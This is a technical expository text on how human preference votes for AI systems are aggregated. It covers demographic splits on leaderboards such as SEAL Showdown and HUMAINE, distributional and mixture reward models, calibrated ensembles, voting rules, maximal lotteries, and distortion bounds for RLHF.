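Some leaderboards collect information about their voters. Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025 with rankings by region, profession and age group, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Its voters are unpaid contributors who get free access to leading systems. They chat with a system of their choice, and the software sometimes prompts them to compare its next reply with one from a rival. Scale AI says it can verify each voter's country, education, profession, language and age.

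According to Scale Labs, profession significantly affects the rankings, and software engineers and non-experts prefer different model families for coding. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives only overall scores, with margins of about 5 to 10 points, so it doesn't show how large the differences between groups are.

The margins for a small group would be much wider. Scale AI reports on groups with at least 100 users, and about 60% of its users had made three or fewer comparisons. If 100 users made three comparisons each, the 13 systems on the leaderboard would each have about 46 contests and a margin of roughly ±100 Elo points. The whole leaderboard spanned only 120 points. Groups with more users or more active users would have narrower margins.

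HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research recruitment company Prolific, offers more evidence about the size of the differences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 paid participants in the US and UK compared 28 systems. Participants chose their own topics and sent each message to two systems at once, for at least three turns. The researchers recruited 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

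The researchers' overall score for a system is the number of points it would be expected to earn if it met each of the other 27 systems once, with half a point for a tie. Dividing that number by 27 gives a Borda score, which they calculated from a fitted model. They also adjusted the results to match census data.

For voters of a given age, ethnicity and political affiliation, the model sets the strength of system i at

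θ_i + u_i(age) + u_i(ethnicity) + u_i(politics),

where θ_i is its overall strength and each u is an adjustment for one characteristic. Because the adjustments simply add up, the model can't represent a preference that only young conservatives have, for example.

| Characteristic | Average difference between a system's rank in a group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
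| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, a system from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among older users in both countries.

Each group had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. If the researchers had analysed each group separately, each system's score would have had a margin of error of about ±50 to ±60 Elo points. Neighbouring systems are 10 points apart, so errors of that size would move a typical system about two places, which is more than the average difference for politics or ethnicity.

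To reduce the noise, Petrova and colleagues used partial pooling, which moves each group's scores towards the overall scores. Scores move further for groups with less data. If a group's own votes put a system 60 points above its overall score, the model might report a difference of 30. This gives steadier rankings but can understate how much the tastes of small groups differ from the overall result.

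The age differences are unlikely to be only noise. Participants are split into only three age bands, so each band should have more data than most of the ethnic and political groups, yet the differences between age bands are the largest. But older and younger people may have asked about different things, so the results don't show that they would disagree about the same replies.

### When one ranking is better

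A ranking that uses everyone's votes has much less noise than one that uses only a small group's votes, but it may misrepresent that group's preferences. An evaluator can compare the two errors using the standard error given earlier, about 347/√n. If a group's true scores typically differ from the overall scores by d points, the group's own ranking becomes more accurate when each system has more than (347/d)² contests within the group.

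| Typical difference from the overall scores | Contests needed per system | Votes needed for 28 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 301 | about 4,200 |
| 50 points | 48 | about 670 |
| 100 points | 12 | about 170 |

By this measure, HUMAINE's groups had enough votes to justify separate rankings if their scores typically differed from the overall scores by 30 points or more. For an Arena user with 59 votes on 20 systems, the typical difference would need to be more than 140 points. The global ranking is therefore probably better for most individual users than one fitted only to their own votes, though partial pooling can do better than either.

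A single ranking also predicts the average vote well. The slope of 0.99 that Bakshi and colleagues found for unrelated systems applies to about 89% of Arena's votes. They also tested more flexible models that gave each system several numbers instead of one. Without information about which systems were related, these models improved predictions of new votes by at most about 0.02% and did worse on pairs they hadn't seen. Correcting the scores for related systems moved a system by 2.2 Elo points on average and 8 at most.

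The average is what matters to someone choosing one system for many people, such as a school buying a chatbot for all its students. It is also a reasonable guide for a new user who doesn't yet know what they like. Someone who can try several systems would do better with a varied set.

Even when a group needs to choose only one system, the average should reflect the preferences of the people the choice is for. In SEAL Showdown's report, 58% of users were aged 18 to 34. Suppose 60% of voters in that age group prefer one system to another, but only 45% of older voters do. On a leaderboard with that mix of ages, the system wins with 53.7% of the votes. In a workforce where 30% of people are under 35, it would lose with 49.5%.

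## Which scoring methods keep the spread of opinion visible?

Some methods give each output a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Others fit separate scores for groups of raters, individual raters or members of an ensemble. All of these can show that an output is contested, but reliably identifying who disagrees about what usually requires a record of which votes came from the same rater.

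### A distribution for each output

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a reward model to predict a range of values for each output. The range represents how the output's value varies with hidden context, such as who is judging it. Unlike a margin of error, it doesn't shrink to zero as votes accumulate.

Training uses ordinary pairwise votes. For each vote, the model predicts one distribution for the winner and another for the loser, then calculates the probability that a value drawn from the winner's distribution is higher than one drawn from the loser's. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all votes.

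In the mean-and-variance version, each output has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When a rater prefers output a to output b, the loss is

−ln Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) ).

This is Thurstone's full model without the term that links the two outputs.

The categorical version uses a fixed set of evenly spaced values, u_1 to u_n. The model predicts p(u_i | a), the probability that output a has each value, and the loss is

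−ln Σ_i Σ_j p(u_i | a) · p(u_j | b) · c_ij,

where c_ij is 1 if u_i is higher than u_j, ½ if they are equal and 0 if u_i is lower.

In the running example, 55 raters rank the outputs L > M > A > R and 45 rank them R > M > A > L. Both versions can fit these votes.

| Output | Mean-and-variance version | Categorical version with values 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| L | Mean 6, standard deviation 50 | 55% at 4, 45% at 1 |
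| M | Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 100% at 3 |
| A | Mean −1, standard deviation 0.5 | 100% at 2 |
| R | Mean −6, standard deviation 50 | 45% at 4, 55% at 1 |

The normal distributions reproduce every win rate to within two percentage points, and the categories reproduce them exactly. Both versions give L and R a wide spread because of the flat win rates described earlier.

### One wide hump or two peaks

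Only the categorical version shows that the raters fall into two groups. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 55 raters value L at 10 and the other 45 value it at 0. The mean value is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 5.

| Value of L | Actual raters | Normal distribution with the same mean and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 45% | 31% |
| 3 to 8 | 0% | 38% |
| Above 8 | 55% | 31% |

A normal distribution has one peak, so it represents the split as a wide hump that is highest at 5.5, a value no rater gives L.

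A distribution over categories can have two peaks, but its mean depends on which categories the developer chooses. With four values, L has a mean of 2.65 and M has a mean of 3, so M ranks first. If the developer added a fifth value, the model could move the upper peaks of L and R from 4 to 5 and leave everything else in place. The predicted win rates would stay the same, so both versions would fit the votes equally well, but L's mean would rise to 3.2 and L would rank first.

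### How much of the variation depends on hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the distributions to calculate an explained-variance measure for a whole dataset:

r² = Var(μ_a) / (Var(μ_a) + E[σ_a²]).

The first term is the variance of the outputs' means, and E[σ_a²] is the average variance within each output's distribution. An r² of 1 means an output's value doesn't depend on hidden context. In the four-value fit to the running example, the variance between outputs is 0.14 and the average variance within them is 1.11, so r² is 0.11 and, by this measure, 89% of the variation depends on who is judging.

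They tested the measure on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters were instructed to judge about half of the comparisons on helpfulness and the rest on harmlessness. The model was not given the instruction that applied to each vote.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness votes only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
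| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² fell when the data combined two conflicting purposes, even though the votes weren't labeled by purpose. This was an early result, and the test was fairly easy because the conflict came from two sets of instructions rather than from differences in taste. An r² value is also hard to interpret without a comparison, since 0.53 in the table corresponds to a conflict in one version and a single purpose in the other.

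### Later attempts to measure the spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain one reason the mean-and-variance version is hard to interpret. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. A standard deviation of 50 therefore has no meaning on its own, although r² is unaffected because it is a ratio. When they trained the model on real votes, its predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and it performed about as well as ordinary Bradley–Terry.

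Their solution is to add two labels for individual outputs, which record whether the output clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and that shares q_1 and q_2 of raters think an output clears them. If z_1 = Φ⁻¹(q_1) and z_2 = Φ⁻¹(q_2), then

σ = 1 / (z_1 − z_2) and μ = σ · z_1.

| Output | Clears the low bar | Clears the high bar | Mean | Standard deviation |
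|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Contested | 55% | 45% | 0.5 | 3.98 |

The two outputs have the same mean, but the contested one has ten times the spread.

Fang and colleagues tested this method on four datasets with divided votes. When they trained a small Llama model on the MultiPref dataset discussed earlier, the extra labels raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, however, ordinary Bradley–Terry scored 59.3%, while versions with the extra labels scored 56.3% and 58.2%. The extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so the improvement on RewardBench doesn't show that the predicted spreads match disagreement among people.

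Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, use a method that doesn't fix the shape of the distribution in advance. The model starts with a random number and, guided by the prompt and the response, refines it in steps into a score. Repeating the process produces a distribution that can have any number of peaks. They report that multiple peaks were more pronounced for responses on which human ratings disagreed more.

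An output's scores can have several peaks even when raters agree about it. When the data contain only pairwise votes, Wang and colleagues create training targets by assigning +0.5 to the preferred response and −0.5 to the rejected one. In the running example, M wins two-thirds of its votes, so two-thirds of its targets would be +0.5 and the rest −0.5. These targets have two peaks even though every rater ranks M second.

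### When one rater's opinions are linked

The main weakness of distributional preference learning is that it draws the values of two outputs independently, although the same rater judges both. In the categorical fit to the running example, 25% of independent draws put both L and R at the bottom. No actual rater ranks both last, because the people who rank L last are the people who rank R first. An evaluator who planned to offer users a choice between L and R would wrongly expect a quarter of them to dislike both.

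Independent draws can also hide a split. Suppose half of the raters love a chatty reply and the other half hate it, but all of them slightly prefer a second version and vote for it over the first. If the model gives each version a distribution with two peaks, it predicts that the second version wins only 75% of the time, because a quarter of the draws pair a low value for the second version with a high value for the first. Training can fit the unanimous vote better by narrowing both distributions, but this makes raters seem less divided over each version than they are.

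Adding correlations to the model doesn't solve the problem if the data contain only pairwise win rates. As described earlier, asking raters to choose the best of three outputs does solve it. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) shows that this doesn't require data on every possible group of three, because the number of groups its method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of outputs instead of the cube.

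### Learning from every rater's label

Zhang and colleagues developed a distributional reward model that learns from every rater's label on a pair, including ties and the strength of each preference. It represents each reply's reward as a normal distribution, and the difference between the two replies' rewards determines the label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training brings the predicted share of each label as close as possible to the share of raters who chose it.

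The table shows the predictions for two pairs in which both replies have the same mean.

| Label | Both standard deviations are 0.3 | Both standard deviations are 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 76% | 19% |
| Slight preference for either reply | 24% | 33% |
| Significant preference for either reply | 0% | 48% |

Bradley–Terry would predict a 50–50 vote for each pair. With the more detailed labels, the model can learn that raters see little difference between the replies in the first pair but disagree sharply about those in the second.

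The model also makes some allowance for links between a rater's opinions. During training, it sets the variance of the difference between replies A and B at

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ rises with the share of raters who called a tie. The reasoning is that raters judge similar replies similarly. But ties are only a rough guide to correlation, since raters may also call a tie between two unrelated replies that happen to be equally good.

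For HelpSteer2, where raters graded each reply from 1 to 5, Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the share of raters who would give each grade, and measured how divisive a reply was by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. The result would be 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20 for the contested output in the first section, which received 45% of each, and 0 for the middling output, which received neither.

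They evaluated the models with AUROC. Here, that is the chance that a model gives a higher disagreement score to a randomly chosen pair with sharply divided votes than to a randomly chosen pair on which raters agree. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority's choice | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
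| Mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' normal model | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Zhang and colleagues' grade model | – | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.16 over standard reward models, from 0.489 to 0.648 on HelpSteer2 and from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref. Part of the gain comes from the standard models scoring slightly below chance. Even the best model would get the order wrong in about 35% of such comparisons, so it is more useful for choosing which outputs to check than for deciding whether a particular output is contested.

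The normal model also predicted which reply raters preferred as well as Bradley–Terry did, with an accuracy of 66.4% on MultiPref compared with 66.3%. The mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning had an accuracy of only 53.3%. That version ignores ties and the strength of preferences, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from its independent draws.

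### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

A mixture of Bradley–Terry models assumes that raters belong to a small number of groups, each with its own scores. If group g contains a share w_g of the raters and gives output i the score θ_ig, then

P(i ≻ j) = Σ_g w_g / (1 + e^−(θ_ig − θ_jg)).

The evaluator doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. A standard fitting algorithm starts with guessed scores for each group and uses each rater's votes to calculate the probability that the rater belongs to each group. It then refits the scores, weighting each rater's votes by these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

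Suppose a provisional fit to the running example gives two groups with the right rankings, and neighbouring outputs in each ranking are 200 Elo points apart. A rater whose votes we haven't seen has a 55% chance of being in the group that ranks L first. That chance rises to 91% if they prefer L to M, 97% if they also prefer L to A, and 99.9% if they prefer L to R as well.

The final fit would have one group with 55% of the raters and the ranking L > M > A > R, and another with 45% and the ranking R > M > A > L. As before, the evaluator would need a penalty to keep the scores finite.

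If the votes are anonymous, only the true rankings fit the win rates when the evaluator allows two groups, but other rankings also fit when the evaluator allows three.

| Ranking | Actual raters | Alternative with three groups |
|---|---|---|
| L > M > A > R | 55% | 10% |
| R > M > A > L | 45% | 0% |
| L > R > M > A | 0% | 45% |
| M > A > R > L | 0% | 45% |

The actual and alternative populations produce the same win rate for every pair. In the alternative population, 45% of raters rank M first, although no actual rater does. R is second or third for 90% of the alternative raters, although every actual rater ranks it first or last. A mixture model fitted to anonymous votes could therefore make R look fairly middling.

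### Ensembles that reproduce the vote shares

Raters may not fall into stable groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences change with context and that people who match on every recorded characteristic can still disagree sharply. They propose using a weighted ensemble of reward models, without assuming that each model represents a real group.

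On every pair, each member of the ensemble casts its whole weight for the output that it scores higher. If p is the share of raters who prefer one output to another, and p̂ is the total weight of the members that do, the calibration error is the average of

(p̂ − p)²

over all pairs. An ensemble with no error is perfectly pairwise calibrated. For example, if 55% of raters prefer L to M, members with 55% of the weight must score L higher.

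In the running example, both populations in the table above would make perfectly calibrated ensembles, with one member for each ranking. The first would show that L and R are contested and that everyone ranks M second. The second would wrongly show M as many people's first choice. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching the votes on pairs doesn't guarantee the right share of first places. They aim to find any ensemble that reproduces the vote shares, not to recover the actual groups.

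Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is provably computationally hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. A small error is easier to achieve in principle, because an average error of ε requires a number of members proportional only to 1/ε. The practical method builds the ensemble one member at a time. It trains each new member on the remaining differences between the ensemble's votes and the raters' votes, then adjusts all the weights. If 70% of raters prefer one reply and the first member prefers it too, the ensemble gives that reply a 100% share, which is 30 points too high, so training pushes the next member towards the other reply.

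Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models on each of four datasets, three with human raters and one with simulated ones. Two to four models were enough for a lower error than any single model that casts its whole vote for one output in each pair. The gains tapered off after about six.

A single fixed ranking is a weak baseline, as the running example shows. A model that always follows the majority has an average error of 0.169, while ordinary Bradley–Terry has an error of only 0.022 if we use its predicted probabilities instead of counting its preferred output as 100% of the vote. The results therefore show that an ensemble represents divided votes better than one fixed ranking does, but not that it predicts vote shares better than Bradley–Terry.

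The ensemble members ranked responses differently from one another, so they weren't just copies of one model. But members can differ without matching any actual group of raters, as in the second ensemble for the running example.

Calibration is also hard to measure with few raters. When a population is evenly split, using the votes of four randomly chosen raters adds an average of 0.0625 to the measured error, even for a perfect ensemble. With 25 raters, the average falls to 0.01. The human datasets in the study averaged between 3.5 and about 7.6 raters per pair.

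### Models of individual raters

If the data record who cast each vote, a model can learn to predict each person's preferences. Few people cast enough votes to train a separate model, so per-user reward models share most of what they learn across users, as the survey by Halpern and colleagues explains. One approach gives every user the same set of components and estimates how much weight each user puts on each one.

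The running example needs only one component of taste. Each output's score is its shared quality plus the product of its taste value and the user's weight.

| Output | Shared quality | Taste value | Score for a user with weight +1 | Score for a user with weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| M | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| R | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

The model would assign weights near +1 to 55 raters and near −1 to 45. Only L and R would have nonzero taste values, which would identify them as the outputs that divide the raters.

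Sharing components greatly reduces the number of votes needed from each user. Suppose each pair of outputs differs by one unit of log-odds on the taste component. About 16 votes would give a user's weight a standard error of 0.5, while scoring 20 systems separately for that user, with the same standard error for each, would take about 160. The reduction depends on having enough other users to learn the components from, and on the components capturing what the new user cares about. Even 16 votes may be more than most visitors to a public website will cast.

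There is some evidence that personalised predictions can work, including the small test by Gârbacea and colleagues described earlier. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also report that modelling the correlations between a person's opinions improved such predictions on several real datasets.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) use predictions for individual raters to assemble panels. A developer decides how many jury seats go to people with particular characteristics. The software fills the seats with raters from the dataset, predicts how each would judge a new item, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of the averages.

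Suppose a developer fills half of a 12-seat jury with people who value output L at 10 and half with people who value it at 0. L's average would be 5, the same as for an output that all 12 jurors value at 5. If L's supporters had eight seats, its average would rise to 6.7. Jury learning makes this choice of weights explicit, but the final number can still hide a split, so the software also provides visualisations for exploring how the jury reached its result.

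The jurors' votes are predictions, so their accuracy depends on the data about the people they represent. A developer could ask a language model to play each juror instead of collecting those data. But Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models asked to adopt a particular viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers and miss subtler differences between groups.

### What to report about a contested output

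At minimum, a report on a contested output should give the vote shares by group, the number of raters and a measure of spread. Suppose that 60 of the raters in the running example are under 35 and 40 are older, and that L's supporters include 45 of the younger raters and ten of the older ones. An evaluator could report the results for L and M like this:

| | L | M |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 100 | 100 |
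| Average win rate against the other three outputs | 55% | 67% |
| Raters under 35 who prefer it in the L–M comparison (60 raters) | 75% (±11 points) | 25% (±11 points) |
| Raters 35 and over who prefer it in the L–M comparison (40 raters) | 25% (±13 points) | 75% (±13 points) |
| Raters who rank it first | 55% | 0% |
| Raters who rank it last | 45% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of its place in the ranking | 1.5 | 0 |

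M has the higher average win rate, but the group shares show that younger raters mostly prefer L. Such differences are easy to miss in a combined result, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting can under-represent some sociodemographic groups. The margin of error for each group depends on how many raters it has. With only ten older raters, the margin for their 25% would be about ±27 points.

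A measure of spread is not enough without the vote shares. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance but opposite meanings. Similarly, L and R both have a standard deviation of 1.5 places, but most raters rank L first and R last.

The last three rows of the table require each rater's full ranking. If the votes are anonymous, the evaluator can still report L's win rate against each opponent and the number of votes behind it. The evaluator would then need to name the model used for any estimate of spread, because another model could fit the same votes with a different spread. If some raters judged the same pair twice, the evaluator should also report how often they gave the same answer both times. Saravanan and colleagues use this rate to distinguish firm disagreement from indecision.

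## Which selection rules treat contested outputs differently?

Rules based on majorities or first-place rankings can pick a contested output if it has enough supporters. Borda's rule and rules that protect the least satisfied raters more often pick an output ranked in the middle. Other rules avoid a single winner by offering several outputs or alternating between them.

### Seven rules and one set of votes

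In the running example, 55 raters rank the outputs L > M > A > R and 45 rank them R > M > A > L.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Picks the output with the most first places | L |
| Instant runoff | Removes the output with the fewest first places, passes its votes to those raters' next choices, and repeats until one output has a majority | L |
| Condorcet methods | Pick the output that wins a majority vote against every other, if there is one | L |
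| Borda | Picks the output with the highest average win rate | M |
| Worse-off group by rank | Picks the output whose lowest place in any group's ranking is highest | M |
| Random rater | Follows the first choice of a randomly drawn rater | L 55% of the time, R 45% |
| Proportional choice of two | Picks two outputs so that each large enough group gets one it ranks highly | L and R |

Plurality, instant runoff and Condorcet methods all choose L because the same 55 raters, a majority, rank it first. Instant runoff therefore stops at the first count, and L wins its pairwise contests with M, A and R. Borda's rule chooses M, which scores 0.667 to L's 0.55.

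M also wins under the rule that protects the worse-off group, because both groups rank it second. L and R each come last in one group, and A is third in both. Group size doesn't affect this rule, so M would still win if 99 raters ranked L first and only one ranked it last.

If we draw one rater at random and select that rater's first choice, each output's chance of being selected equals the share of raters who rank it first. Raters have no reason to misreport their favourite, because a rater's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then their first choice is selected. But M is never selected, because no rater ranks it first, even though none ranks it below second.

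The single transferable vote is a common rule for choosing several winners in proportion to their support. With 100 raters and two places, an output needs 34 votes to win, and L and R both have more. If the groups had 70 and 30 members, R would fall short. L's 36 surplus votes would transfer to M, and L and M would win.

Plurality, instant runoff and Condorcet methods can disagree when some raters put a middling output first. Suppose 40 raters rank three outputs L > M > R, 35 rank them R > M > L, and 25 rank them M > L > R. Plurality picks L, which has 40 first places. Instant runoff removes M, whose 25 votes go to L, and L wins 65–35. But M beats L by 60 votes to 40 and R by 65 to 35, so a Condorcet method picks M. Instant runoff can remove a compromise early because too few raters rank it first, while a Condorcet method picks any output that beats every other output head to head, whether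 it is contested or middling.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Sometimes no output beats all the others, and a Condorcet method needs a further rule to pick a winner. A maximal lottery instead assigns a probability to each output. It starts from the majority margin between outputs i and j,

m_ij = P(i ≻ j) − P(j ≻ i),

so a 55–45 vote has a margin of 0.10. The lottery p* is the solution to

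p* ∈ argmax_p min_q Σ_i Σ_j p_i · q_j · m_ij,

where p and q are probability distributions over the outputs. In words, if we draw one output from p* and another from any rival distribution q, raters prefer the one from p* at least as often as the other on average. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later developed it.

In the running example, the maximal lottery puts all its weight on L, because a lottery that put 20% on other outputs would lose to L by an average margin of 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. The maximal lottery would still put all its weight on L if L won its contests by only 51–49. The 45 raters who rank L last would get L every time, so a maximal lottery doesn't in general preserve a minority's view.

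The lottery mixes outputs when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 100 raters rank three other outputs as follows.

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | X > Y > Z |
| 35 | Y > Z > X |
| 25 | Z > X > Y |

Suppose raters prefer X to Y by 65–35, Y to Z by 75–25, and Z to X by 60–40. Whichever output an evaluator chooses, a majority prefers another. The maximal lottery picks X with probability 50%, Y with 20% and Z with 30%. Its average margin against X is 0.20 × (−0.30) + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0, and its average margins against Y and Z are also zero.

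These probabilities differ from the first-place shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. In a cycle of three, each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The mixture therefore resolves the cycle, but it doesn't represent groups of raters in proportion to their size.

Unlike Borda's rule, a maximal lottery chooses L whether or not A is included. Adding exact copies of an output only splits its probability among them. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change the lottery, however similar they are.

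Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training a language model. Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced it in 2024. If π and π′ are two versions of the model, the method looks for

π* ∈ argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. In practice, developers train the model to produce responses that beat those of its own earlier versions, using a second model to predict which response people would prefer. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no limit on training, the ideal result is the maximal lottery. In the running example, the trained model would always answer with L.

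### When the lottery changes abruptly

A small change in who votes can greatly change a maximal lottery. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three systems and two language groups. In both groups, system 1 beats system 2 and system 2 beats system 3. System 1 beats system 3 among English speakers but loses to it among Spanish speakers. Every margin is 0.6, or an 80–20 vote.

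| Share of votes from English speakers | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With 49% English speakers, the combined votes form a cycle, and with 51% system 1 beats both rivals.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the margin in the least favourable mix of groups. They divided Arena's votes into four groups by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest system on average. The robust lottery spread its weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and its win rate in its worst language group was higher than the ordinary lottery's.

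If the evaluator treats the 55 and the 45 raters in the running example as separate groups, the robust lottery picks L and R with 50% probability each. Its win rate within each group is then at least 25% against any output. Picking only L or only M would guarantee a win rate of 0%, because in each case one group always prefers some other output.

Like the rule based on ranks, the robust lottery protects both groups regardless of their size, but it gives M no weight. This is because the lottery considers how often M loses to a group's favourite, while the rank-based rule uses M's place in the ranking. The robust lottery also requires the evaluator to decide which groups count. Dividing the same votes by age instead of language could produce a different result.

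### How much average value can a rule lose?

Votes don't reveal the average value of each output, as explained earlier, but researchers can calculate how badly a rule might do. The distortion of a rule is the highest possible value of

average value of the best output / average value of the output the rule chooses

over all the populations that fit the assumptions. In the example with numerical values, L had a mean of 5.5 and M had a mean of 5.0, so choosing M gives a ratio of 1.1 for that population. Distortion is the ratio for the worst possible population.

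Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated bounds on the distortion of Bradley–Terry scores and maximal lotteries. They assume that each rater values every output between 0 and 1 and votes with some randomness. The chance that a rater who values two outputs at u_i and u_j prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−η · (u_i − u_j))),

where η is the same for everyone. A higher η means that raters choose the output they value more often. The bounds apply when there are unlimited votes.

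For a maximal lottery, the distortion is

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

For Bradley–Terry scores, it is at most D² when an evaluator draws the two outputs in each pair independently and picks the output with the highest score.

| Chance that a rater picks an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | η | Maximal lottery | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
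| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

In the second row, a maximal lottery always provides at least 43% of the best possible average value, while Bradley–Terry guarantees 18%. Bradley–Terry's true worst case may be less severe than its upper bound, but Gölz and colleagues proved that it is always worse than D, and at least about twice D when η is large.

More reliable raters make the worst case worse because inconsistent votes carry information about strength of preference, and as η rises, even a slight preference leads to a consistent vote. Raters who always choose the output they value more, like those in the running example, correspond to an infinite η, where these bounds give no guarantee.

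The proof for maximal lotteries has two steps. Let U(x) be the average value of output x and let c be

c = [1 / (1 + e^(−η)) − ½] / η.

Gölz and colleagues first show that, for any two outputs,

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ η · [¼ · U(x) − c · U(y)].

This inequality puts a straight-line limit on the curved Bradley–Terry probabilities. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its votes against every output, including the one with the highest average value. The left-hand side is therefore at least zero when x is drawn from the lottery and y is the best output, which gives

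U(best) / U(lottery) ≤ 1 / (4c) = D.

Borda's rule compares each output only with the outputs as a group. The proof therefore requires two comparisons, one between the winner and the group and one between the group and the best output, and each weakens the bound by a factor of D.

If each rater votes only once, no rule can guarantee a distortion lower than D for every number of outputs. Suppose η is 4.6, and 10.5% of raters value one output at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 89.5% value that output at 0 and all the others at 0.05. The minority almost always votes for its favourite, and the majority votes against it slightly more often than not, so the votes on every pair split about 50–50. The minority's favourite has an average value of 0.105, about 2.3 times the 0.045 of every other output, but it can't be identified from the votes. If there are many outputs, any rule will almost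 certainly select a different one.

A high average value also doesn't mean that everyone does well. In the running example, L has the highest mean even though it is worth nothing to 45 raters. Gölz and colleagues describe high average value as necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population.

### When the training data don't match the model

Bradley–Terry scores can do much worse when developers use them to train a language model, because training usually keeps the model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c, in which nearly all comparisons involve c but the original model almost never produces it.

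Suppose η is 10 and most raters value a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while 16 in every 100,000 value b at 1 and the others at 0. Because of these few raters, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher score than a. Training can't make c common enough to matter, so the choice is between a and b, and the higher score favours b. But a's average value is 0.1, more than 600 times b's average of 0.00016. Nash learning has a distortion of about 5 at this η, even with the same limit on training.

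In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this kind of failure to a mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the original model produces. When the two sets of responses matched, a version of training that limits extreme scores had distortion at most proportional to η. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Developers can therefore avoid much of the danger by collecting votes on responses the original model produces.

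The results also apply to leaderboards. Gölz and colleagues warn that some uneven ways of choosing pairs can cause an unlimited loss of average value, which is a concern for Arena. Arena's reweighting addresses uneven pairings, but it can't supply the missing information about how strongly raters prefer one output to another. These figures are all worst cases and don't measure how much value real leaderboards lose.

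### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF is a training method that aims to raise the result of whichever group does worst. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on a reward model's scores. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first sort raters into groups and fit a reward model to each. They then look for the model

π* ∈ argmax_π min_g F_g(π),

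where F_g is the average reward of the responses for group g, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

With the values given earlier for the running example, M is the best choice if we ignore the penalty, because both groups value it at 5, while L and R each give one group nothing. But the method doesn't always select a compromise. If both groups valued M at 4 and A at 3, producing L 44% of the time and R 56% would give each group an average of 4.4, which is better than always producing M.

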